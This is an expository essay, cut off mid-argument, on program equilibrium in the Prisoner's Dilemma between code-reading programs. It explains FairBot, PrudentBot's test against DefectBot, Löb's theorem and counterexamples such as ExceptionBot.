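# When an Opponent Cooperates with DefectBot: Deciding Whether Your Own Defection Would Go Unanswered

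## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. In one version, which economists and logicians have studied since the 1980s, the players are computer programs that meet once, and each receives the other's source code as input before choosing a move.

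Suppose you are one of these programs, and you establish from the opponent's code that it cooperates with DefectBot, the program that defects against every opponent. This doesn't prove that it would also cooperate with you if you defected, because it has your code too, and its move may depend on what that code does. Defecting earns you one point more than cooperating if the opponent would cooperate with you either way, but one point less if it would cooperate only when you do.

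### The ordinary game

The payoffs are as follows, with yours first in each cell.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these numbers and listed three arguments for defecting. The first is that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The second is that defecting guarantees you at least 1, while cooperating may leave you with 0. The third, which he thought most powerful, is dominance. If the opponent cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if the opponent defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns you one more point either way, so you do not need to guess what the opponent will do.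 Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

In 1966, the psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport gave a reason to cooperate anyway. If both players are fully rational and in the same position, the reasoning that leads one to a move should lead the other to the same move. The only outcomes left to compare are then 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so cooperating is better. Howard found this argument strange and chose not to discuss the puzzles about free will and backward causation that surround it. He built a model that replaces people with programs and doesn't assume that the players are rational.

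### What reading code changes

Dominance compares your two moves within one column of the table, holding the opponent's move fixed. This is no longer safe once the opponent receives your code, because changing your program changes the opponent's input, which can change its move. Howard took the idea of programs that read each other's code from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode the full text of a program) written on their foreheads.

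The obvious way for a program to use its opponent's code is to run that code with its own code as input and respond to the output. Howard pointed out that if both programs do this, each run starts a run of the other program, so neither ever finishes.

Howard's own solution, the exact-copy program, does not use prediction. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical character for character, and defects otherwise. Later authors call it CliqueBot. A program cannot contain its whole text as a part of itself, so Howard's version consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quoted passage, and that the rest is that passage again inside quotation marks. He printed a working version in the programming language BASIC.

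To show that this beats plain defection, Howard imagined a tournament with five exact-copy programs and five that always defect, where each pair plays once. A program that always defects gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. An exact-copy program also gets 1 point from each of its five games against the defectors, but it gets 2 from each of its four games against its copies, for a total of 13.

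R. P. McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, as Howard learned when his own paper was about to go to print. Tennenholtz (2004) found it again in *Program Equilibrium* and introduced the general concept of a program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs such that neither player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own program. This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs and the programs choose the moves. Two exact-copy programs form a program equilibrium. They cooperate with each other, so each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the exact-copy program defects against it, and that player gets at most 1.

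Reading code adds this cooperative equilibrium but doesn't remove the one in which both programs defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against an opponent that defects whatever it reads.

The weakness of the exact-copy program is that it cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own exactly. Howard himself saw that adding a few spaces to one line, and adjusting the quoted passage to match, produces a second program that works the same way but defects against the first. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) gives a historical example. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, and McAfee specified his in the language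 of recursion theory, a branch of mathematical logic. They had independently found the same way to cooperate, but their programs would have defected against each other.

### DefectBot, CooperateBot and FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for programs that respond to how an opponent behaves, regardless of how its code is written. They began with the two simplest programs, DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Both receive the opponent's code but don't use it.

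They also named a property that anyone submitting a program would want. A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it never gets the payoff of 0. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates. The exact-copy program is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its copies, which cooperate back. CooperateBot is exploitable because any program can defect against it while it cooperates.

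The first serious candidate from Barasz and colleagues is FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot can easily prove this about CooperateBot, so it cooperates and both get 2. It can't prove this about DefectBot, so it defects and both get 1. Barasz and colleagues consider cooperating with CooperateBot a fault, since FairBot could have had 3 by defecting, and they designed PrudentBot to correct it.

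In this definition, "prove" means to find a formal proof, which is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check such a list mechanically, and it can search for proofs by generating every possible list in turn, starting with the shortest. FairBot uses the axioms of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. PA can deal with programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number, and each step of running it as a calculation. "This opponent cooperates when its input is FairBot's code" then becomes a long but precise statement of arithmetic, and FairBot searches for a proof of it in PA. To do this, FairBot's code has to refer to itself, which the self-quotation trick makes possible.

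FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and soundness guarantees that the opponent then does cooperate.

FairBot as defined is an idealisation, because it must find out whether a proof of any length exists, and no program can do that for every statement. A version that could run has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and defect if it finds none within that limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that the central result about FairBot still holds for this version when the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues study the limited version under the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and have formalised the theory of such programs in Lean 4, a language in which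 a computer checks every step of a proof. The unlimited FairBot is easier to reason about, and the difference does not affect the argument below.

### What PA cannot prove about FairBot

FairBot defects against DefectBot. It may come as a surprise that PA cannot prove this.

PA proves that DefectBot defects against FairBot, since this follows directly from DefectBot's code. So PA could prove that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot only if PA were inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so in that case FairBot would find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot.

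Almost everyone thinks PA is consistent. If it is, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. So PA cannot rule out that FairBot's search succeeds, and therefore cannot prove the true statement "FairBot defects against DefectBot".

PA+1 adds the missing assumption, that PA is consistent, as an axiom. It can therefore prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation, so that FairBot's search fails and FairBot defects. If an opponent works by searching for proofs in PA, proving that it defects against DefectBot generally takes a stronger theory than PA, because one has to show that its search fails.

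### Löb's theorem

It is not obvious whether two FairBots will cooperate with each other. The answer comes from a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □P stands for the statement of arithmetic that PA proves P.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves "if □P, then P", then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" only for sentences it proves anyway, although it seems that PA should be able to prove this about any sentence. For example, let P be "0 = 1". If PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", then by the theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, and PA would be inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's theorem again, because "0 = 1 is not provable" expresses PA's consistency.

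Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps. Suppose PA proves "if □P, then P". Add the denial of P to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that P is false and therefore, by "if □P, then P", that PA does not prove P. This means that adding the denial of P to PA leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So PA together with the denial of P is inconsistent, which means that PA alone proves P.

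### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though most people expect them to defect when they first hear the question. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try it without a hint, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself. They expect defection because each FairBot cooperates only after it finds a proof that the other one does, and neither is programmed to go first. It therefore seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect.

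The proof that two copies of FairBot cooperate is very short, and Barasz and colleagues credit it to Vladimir Slepnev. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. By its definition, FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. When the opponent is another FairBot, what PA has to prove is P itself. So if PA proves P, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and P is true.
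2. Step 1 uses nothing beyond FairBot's code, and PA can carry it out. Hence PA proves "if □P, then P".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. The proof that each FairBot searches for therefore exists. Each one finds it and cooperates.

The mistaken argument failed because one FairBot can learn the other's move without following the other's search to its end. The proof uses Löb's theorem to derive the conclusion from the form of the code, without following either search.

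Since both players have the same code in this version, one might suspect that FairBot is only a complicated way of recognising a copy. It is not, and a second version of the proof makes that clear. Take two FairBots whose authors wrote them separately. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The first program cooperates if PA proves B, and the second cooperates if PA proves A, so PA proves both

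- if □B, then A;
- if □A, then B.

Now suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it proves A and it proves B, so by the two lines above both A and B hold. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if □(A and B), then A and B". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B". The argument never assumes that the texts match. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that a FairBot in BASIC and a FairBot in the language of recursion theory would cooperate, whereas Howard's and McAfee's programs would not if they were written in different languages.

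Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium, in which each gets 2. A player who switched programs could do better only by getting 3, which would require defecting against a FairBot that cooperates. That is impossible because FairBot is unexploitable.

Two FairBots cooperate because of which move they try to prove and which one they fall back on when the search fails, not because logic favours cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) by swapping the labels. He describes a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two of these programs defect against each other. Because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate rather than to defect, it avoids being exploited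 and also cooperates with other FairBots.

Other programs run the opponent's code instead of proving things about it, which can work even when the code is too opaque for proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a program that avoids the endless regress Howard described. With some small probability it cooperates without simulating anything, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move, so a chain of such programs simulating one another eventually ends.

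### Two questions about one opponent

You have the opponent's code, you have established that it cooperates with DefectBot, and you are about to choose a move. You might ask two questions about this opponent that are easy to confuse.

**Does it cooperate with DefectBot?** The answer depends on what the opponent's program does when its input is DefectBot's code. You have the code of both programs, and DefectBot always defects. You may be able to find the answer by proof or by running the opponent on that input.

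**Would it still cooperate with me if I defected?** This is the question your payoff depends on. It concerns what the opponent's program does when given your code, assuming your code leads to defection. If the opponent would still cooperate, defecting gets you 3. If it wouldn't, defecting gets you 1, and you may be giving up a payoff of 2.

For the programs described so far, the two questions happen to have the same answer, which helps explain why people treat them as one. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and would cooperate with you whatever you did. DefectBot, the exact-copy program and FairBot are all unexploitable, so they do not cooperate with DefectBot, or with you if you defect. But four programs are a small sample, and three of them do not cooperate with DefectBot, so they would never have put you in this position.

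Oesterheld, talking to Filan, says a player wants the second question answered before exploiting an opponent, and he regards checking how the opponent treats DefectBot as a rather different thing. He also points to a difficulty that only the second question has, which is that you ask it while still working out what to do. If you end up cooperating, your code never defects, so no one could find out how the opponent would respond to your defection by running the two programs.

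## Why and how PrudentBot tests its opponent against DefectBot

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to earn the extra point that FairBot forgoes by cooperating with CooperateBot, while still getting FairBot to cooperate. PrudentBot tells CooperateBot and FairBot apart by what each does against DefectBot.

### Why exploit an unconditional cooperator?

The dominance argument works again when the opponent is CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates whatever code it receives, so you can hold its move fixed and compare your two payoffs, 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating.

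Binmore, who had suggested that players exchange Gödel numbers, thought that a theory of rational play should cover such opponents. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares players who can only reason about opponents like themselves to a bridge expert who usually loses, and who explains that his play was correct and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too. Binmore concluded that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He also thought that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational, but Barasz and colleagues disagree. They want a program that exploits CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot, since defecting against FairBot gets you 1 instead of 2.

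Many people will still feel uneasy about defecting against a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues try to remove this unease with an example. You have a common cold and must decide whether to go out. You would prefer to stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where it might cause a full outbreak. Going out counts as cooperating with the virus, because it helps the virus spread, and staying at home counts as defecting. The virus cooperates by leaving you only mildly ill. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the virus acts as CooperateBot because cold viruses almost never mutate in this way. Nobody would conclude that you owe it to the virus to go out and infect your friends.

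Barasz and colleagues call the example facetious, but they use it to make a serious point. Agents in the world aren't labeled as agents, and on a broad enough reading almost anything could count as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. In a blog post announcing their work, Patrick LaVictoire wrote that any natural process that doesn't predict your actions is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. He didn't want a program to make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

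This argument applies only to opponents whose cooperation doesn't depend on yours. Barasz and colleagues add in a footnote that one might well negotiate with a virus intelligent enough to predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

CooperateBot returns the same output for every input, so it doesn't trust anyone. Barasz and colleagues warn that it is too tempting to think of these programs as people, in reply to the objection that FairBot deserves credit for returning the cooperation of a program that trusts everyone blindly.

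Their second reply covers cases in which you do care what happens to the opponent. The payoffs are supposed to include everything you care about, so if you care enough about the opponent, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each point the opponent gets is worth *w* points to you. If the opponent cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* to you and defecting is worth 3, because the opponent then gets nothing. If the opponent defects, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, cooperating is better if *w* is greater than ½, so you should cooperate whatever the opponent does and have no reason to test it first.

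I think this answers worries about the opponent's welfare, but it doesn't address the objection that taking advantage of trust is wrong in itself.

### Gauthier's conditional cooperator and Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

Two decades before PrudentBot, philosophers disagreed about whether a rational player should cooperate with unconditional cooperators. David Gauthier had proposed a "constrained maximizer", also called a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with those who cooperate and refuses to cooperate with those who would exploit it. Like FairBot, it cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, studied programs that could recognise each other's strategies in a single encounter, and objected that a rational player has no reason to spare those who would cooperate anyway. His own "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only with players whose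 cooperation is itself conditional, and defects against everyone else, including unconditional cooperators.

Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperators with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster", and Danielson devoted a chapter of his book to the charge. As Philipps reports it, Danielson answered with an argument about evolution. In a society of conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators do well, and so do the defectors who exploit them. Reciprocal cooperators push out the unconditional cooperators, and the defectors then disappear too because they have no one left to exploit.

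The payoffs in this game support part of that argument. In a large population where everyone plays everyone else, let *f*, *c* and *d* be the shares of FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots. A FairBot averages 2*f* + 2*c* + *d* and a DefectBot averages *f* + 3*c* + *d*, so DefectBots do better than FairBots whenever CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. If the FairBots are replaced by programs that also exploit CooperateBot, in share *p*, those programs average 2*p* + 3*c* + *d*. DefectBots then average *p* + 3*c* + *d*, which is always less.

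Whether cooperation needs this protection is less clear. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. The eight included DefectBot, CooperateBot and DupocBot, the version of FairBot that limits the length of its proofs. Every population ended in full cooperation, and in most, CooperateBot survived alongside DupocBot. These results show that full cooperation doesn't always require driving out the unconditional cooperators, though they aren't a clean test of Danielson's claim because the eight also included programs that exploit CooperateBot.

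Philipps himself objected to the argument on moral grounds. If real people replace the rabbits, it recommends eliminating the weak so that the wicked have no one to prey on. He compared this to getting rid of asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of their main target, and concluded that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed. His conclusion seems right about how to treat people. But the case for PrudentBot requires only the much narrower claim that a program whose whole purpose is to earn points should take 3 points from CooperateBot rather than 2.

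### PrudentBot's two conditions

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if both of these hold:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

Condition 1 is FairBot's condition with PrudentBot in FairBot's place, and condition 2 is the DefectBot test. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes PrudentBot's main goal as defecting against unconditional cooperators. It also extends the definition to programs that choose their moves at random, in which case condition 2 requires a proof that, with high probability, the opponent defects against DefectBot.

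Neither condition is enough by itself. A program with only condition 1 is FairBot, which doesn't exploit CooperateBot. A program called DBot, which Duclaux and colleagues took from a 2013 online tournament, comes close to having only condition 2. It simulates the opponent against DefectBot, defects if the opponent cooperates there, and otherwise cooperates. DBot exploits CooperateBot, but DefectBot defects against itself, so DBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. Because DBot cooperates with DefectBot, two DBots defect against each other.

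This combination was hard to find. LaVictoire recalls in his post on the work of Barasz and colleagues that an earlier design, Masquerade, did almost everything they wanted but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. They found nothing better until Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that works out how any two reasonably simple agents of this kind play against each other.

### How PrudentBot plays

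Barasz and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that PrudentBot is unexploitable, defects against CooperateBot, and cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

It is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, because condition 1 requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

CooperateBot meets condition 1, because its code makes it easy to prove that it cooperates. It doesn't meet condition 2, because it also cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1, if sound, can't prove that CooperateBot defects there. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3.

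The proof that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate reuses the argument about two separately written FairBots.

1. PA+1, unlike PA, can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. So FairBot meets condition 2.
2. PA can check the proof in PA+1, even though it doesn't have the extra axiom itself. So PA proves that FairBot meets condition 2.
3. Only condition 1 is left. PA therefore proves "if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, then PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot".
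4. From FairBot's definition, PA also proves "if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".
5. Steps 3 and 4 have the same form as the two statements about separately written FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives the conclusion that both programs cooperate.

Step 2 is necessary because FairBot searches for proofs in PA alone, and it would not cooperate if PA could not prove that PrudentBot's second search succeeds. PA only needs to prove that PA+1 has a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. It doesn't need to prove the defection itself.

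To show that two PrudentBots cooperate with each other, we first show that PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot. PA+1 can prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation, so DefectBot fails condition 1. PrudentBot therefore meets its own condition 2, and PA can verify this. The rest of the proof is the same as for two copies of FairBot.

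### Why condition 2 uses PA+1

A version of PrudentBot that used PA for both conditions would cooperate with FairBot only if PA proved that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA cannot prove this, because it would then also prove its own consistency. This version would therefore defect against FairBot, and FairBot, being unexploitable, would defect too. Two copies of this version would also defect against each other, since PA cannot prove that they defect against DefectBot either. The modified program would still be unexploitable and get 3 from CooperateBot, but it would get 1 from FairBot and from its own copies, whereas PrudentBot gets 2 in both cases.

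PA+1 is enough for these opponents, but Barasz and colleagues point out that a stronger theory does no harm and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 is PA+2 plus the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on.

A comment on the post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an opponent for which the difference matters. This program cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates with its own copies, and applying the soundness of PA twice shows that it is unexploitable. Yet PrudentBot defects against it. Proving that the program defects against DefectBot requires ruling out that PA proves "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates". If PA proved that, it would be proving its own inconsistency, which happens exactly when PA+1 is inconsistent. PA+1 cannot rule this out without proving its own consistency.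 PA+2 can rule it out, so a PrudentBot that used PA+2 in condition 2 would cooperate with this program, and both would get 2.

PrudentBots that use different theories can fail to cooperate for a similar reason. Suppose one uses PA and PA+1 for its two conditions, and another uses PA+1 and PA+2. The first would have to prove in PA+1 that the other's search in PA+1 fails against DefectBot, and it can't. If the first used PA+100 for condition 2 instead, the two would cooperate.

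Programs that limit the length of their proofs face the problem in another form. When a limited search fails, PA can always prove this by going through all the proofs up to the limit, but the resulting proof may be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues examine a PrudentBot that uses the same theory and the same limit, *k* symbols, for both conditions. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. Nobody knows whether it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies. If it does, their theory, which is essentially PA, can prove in about *k* symbols that none of its proofs of up to about *k* symbols derives a contradiction. It is an open problem whether the theory can do this.

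### The payoffs

The table gives the outcome of every match between the four programs, for the versions without length limits. The row program's payoff comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

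PrudentBot scores the same as FairBot against three of the opponents and one point more against CooperateBot. None of the four programs scores higher than PrudentBot against any opponent in the table.

This would not hold against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with you if and only if PA proves that you cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, and PrudentBot gets only 1. An opponent can reward or punish any feature of your code, so no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, and they consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents it is likely to meet.

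### Why a third program is necessary

PrudentBot's move against FairBot depends on how FairBot would play against DefectBot, in a match that never takes place. Barasz and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.10 that, for a large class of programs, the simpler approach of looking only at the opponent's move in the actual match can't work.

The theorem is about modal agents, whose moves depend only on what can be proved about the opponent's moves against them and against certain simpler programs. It concerns the modal agents that involve no such simpler program. For an agent *X* of this kind, there is a formula φ such that, for every opponent *Z*, PA proves

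*X* cooperates with *Z* if and only if φ("*Z* cooperates with *X*").

The formula may mention the statement "*Z* cooperates with *X*" only inside a □, so *X*'s move depends only on what is provable about the opponent's move. For FairBot, φ(P) is □P, and for the program from the comment above, it is □□P.

**Theorem 4.10.** If PA proves that such an agent *X* cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that *X* cooperates with CooperateBot.

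The proof goes as follows.

1. By assumption, PA proves that *X* cooperates with FairBot. PA can check this proof, so it also proves that the proof exists.
2. FairBot cooperates with *X* if such a proof exists. So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with *X*.
3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with *X*, directly from CooperateBot's code.
4. PA has now proved both "FairBot cooperates with *X*" and "CooperateBot cooperates with *X*", so it proves that the two statements are equivalent. It can also prove that it proves this, and so on, so exchanging one statement for the other inside any number of boxes makes no difference to φ.
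5. Hence PA proves that *X* cooperates with FairBot if and only if *X* cooperates with CooperateBot. By assumption it proves the first, so it proves the second.

If *X* provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with *X*, just as CooperateBot does. An agent that looks only at what is provable about its opponent's move in this match therefore cannot tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart.

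Mutual cooperation with FairBot always requires the proof that the theorem assumes. If your agent cooperates with FairBot but PA can't prove that it does, FairBot finds no proof and defects, and your agent gets 0.

Programs that aren't modal agents can escape it. For example, you could add a line to FairBot that makes it defect against any opponent whose text is identical to CooperateBot's. That line would be as fragile as the exact-copy program, since adding a space to CooperateBot's text would make your program cooperate with it again.

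The theorem shows that some third program is necessary but doesn't specify which. DefectBot is the natural choice because, as the table shows, it is the only one of the four programs against which FairBot and CooperateBot make different moves. Both cooperate with CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot.

### A design that looks only at the actual match

*Yet More Modal Combat*, a later post, tries to avoid using DefectBot as a third program. It considers players that run on physical computers. If PrudentBot models the opponent playing DefectBot, it models a world in which someone has replaced PrudentBot's code with DefectBot's. An intelligent opponent in that world might notice the anomaly and decide that investigating it mattered far more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. You could then learn little from its move about how it normally plays.

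The proposed program uses a weak theory *W* and a strong theory *S*, and considers only the statement that the opponent cooperates with it.

1. If *W* proves the statement, defect.
2. Otherwise, if *S* proves the statement, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Explobot, a name suggested by a commenter, identifies unconditional cooperators by how easy it is to prove things about them. Let *W* be PA and *S* be PA+1. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so Explobot defects at line 1 and gets 3. Explobot is also unexploitable if PA+1 is sound, because it cooperates only after PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates.

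Two Explobots cooperate with each other. If PA proved that one of them cooperates, it could also prove that the other's search at line 1 succeeds. Both programs have the same code, so PA would then prove that both defect, and PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can prove that the search at line 1 fails. That leaves line 2, where they behave like two FairBots that use PA+1. Löb's theorem also holds for PA+1, so both cooperate and get 2.

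However, Explobot and the standard FairBot defect against each other. Suppose FairBot found a proof in PA that Explobot cooperates. PA could check that proof and so prove that FairBot cooperates. Explobot would then defect at line 1, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, FairBot finds no such proof and defects, and Explobot defects as well. A comment on *Yet More Modal Combat* explains that FairBot would have to prove in PA that Explobot's search in PA fails, which it can't do.

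This outcome follows from Theorem 4.10. Explobot is a modal agent that involves no third program, because "PA+1 proves the statement" means the same as "PA proves that the statement holds if PA is consistent". Since Explobot defects against CooperateBot, it can't cooperate with FairBot in the way the theorem describes.

The post says that Explobot cooperates with some FairBots, and suggests that a FairBot with a stronger theory might be one of them. Without limits on proof length, a stronger theory doesn't help. Whatever theory FairBot uses, it cooperates only after finding a finite proof. PA can check that this proof exists, so Explobot defects at line 1. The same reasoning shows that Explobot and PrudentBot defect against each other.

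The post also proposes using one theory for both searches, with a limit on proof length for *S* that is high enough to cover every proof *W* could have found. The search at line 1 may then stop before proving that FairBot cooperates, and a FairBot with a high enough limit can verify that the search fails. But Explobot's treatment of a FairBot then depends on the limits the two programs happen to use.

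Explobot therefore gets 3 from CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, but in the versions without limits it gets only 1 from FairBot, while PrudentBot gets 2. One commenter on the post thought Explobot went too far by defecting against opponents that obviously cooperate. I agree, because an opponent's cooperation may be easy to prove even when it depends entirely on yours.

The same commenter also questioned the worry that had motivated the design. In the formal model, PrudentBot works out what the opponent's program does in another match, where its input is DefectBot's code, so nobody deceives the opponent about whom it is playing. The worry is stronger for an opponent that can observe its surroundings. For that case, the commenter suggested imagining a world in which the match with DefectBot had come about in the ordinary way, with the announcement and everything else the opponent could observe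 consistent with that.

This is a good defence of the test, but it also shows that condition 2 is about a different match from the one PrudentBot is playing. Condition 1 is about the actual match, but only about whether the opponent cooperates there. Neither condition covers what the opponent would do if PrudentBot defected, which SharkBot, a later variant, tries to capture. PrudentBot defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot, even one that would have cooperated with PrudentBot only in return for cooperation.

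## What cooperation with DefectBot shows and what it does not

The reasoning that seems to justify defecting against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot has three steps.

1. The opponent cooperates with DefectBot.
2. So its move does not depend on what its opponent does.
3. So it will cooperate with me even if I defect.

People do reason this way. Alex Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) describes a contest between 21 programs that could read each other's code. In the comments, a reader who hadn't entered said their program would have tested the opponent against about five variants of DefectBot and defected at once if the opponent cooperated with any of them, because such an opponent was "clearly insane and not to be trusted".

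Step 3 does follow from step 2. If the opponent cooperates whatever the other player does, you can defect and collect 3.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because step 1 gives the opponent's output for one input, while step 2 is a claim about its output for every input. The opponent also reads your code. DefectBot contains a single instruction to defect, whereas you examine the opponent's code and draw a conclusion from it. The opponent can therefore tell you apart from DefectBot, and it may treat you differently.

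### ExceptionBot

ExceptionBot is an invented program that first compares the opponent's code with DefectBot's and cooperates if the two are identical. Otherwise it acts as FairBot.

When PrudentBot plays ExceptionBot, both defect:

1. ExceptionBot cooperates with DefectBot. PA+1 proves only true statements, so it can't prove that ExceptionBot defects there. ExceptionBot therefore fails the DefectBot test, and PrudentBot defects.
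2. PrudentBot's code differs from DefectBot's, so ExceptionBot acts as FairBot and searches PA for a proof that PrudentBot cooperates with it. PrudentBot doesn't cooperate, so there is no such proof, and ExceptionBot defects.

Each gets 1. FairBot does better. Its code also differs from DefectBot's, which PA can verify by comparing the two texts. The match is then the same as one between two separately written FairBots, so both cooperate by Löb's theorem and each gets 2.

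CooperateBot also gets 2 from ExceptionBot, and DefectBot gets 3. PrudentBot therefore does worse against this opponent than any of the three simpler programs. It loses the point only because of the DefectBot test, since PrudentBot without that test is FairBot.

PrudentBot could not have earned 3 by defecting in some cleverer way either. ExceptionBot cooperates with a program other than DefectBot only after finding a proof that the program cooperates back, so any such program can get at most 2. Even DefectBot gets only 1 if someone adds a space to its text, because ExceptionBot then no longer recognises it.

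This suggests testing the opponent against several differently coded versions of DefectBot, much as the reader of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* planned to. ExceptionBot would cooperate with one version and defect against the others. That reader would have counted cooperation with a single version as proof of insanity, whereas a mixed result is good evidence that the opponent's move depends on whom it is playing.

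### The same failure without a check on spelling

Testing more spellings of DefectBot doesn't help against an opponent that recognises it by its behaviour. Barasz and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.8 that modal agents respond only to behaviour, in the sense that a modal agent treats two programs alike if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. ExceptionBot isn't a modal agent, because it treats DefectBot and a respelled DefectBot differently.

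It is easy to turn it into one. Replace the comparison of texts with a question about behaviour, so that the revised ExceptionBot follows this rule:

1. If PA proves that the opponent defects against CooperateBot, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, act as FairBot.

PA proves that DefectBot defects against CooperateBot, directly from DefectBot's code. The revised program therefore cooperates with DefectBot in any spelling.

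PrudentBot also defects against CooperateBot, so you might expect line 1 to apply to PrudentBot as well. It doesn't, because PA can't prove that PrudentBot defects there:

- CooperateBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot. So PrudentBot defects against it only if PA+1 has no proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot.
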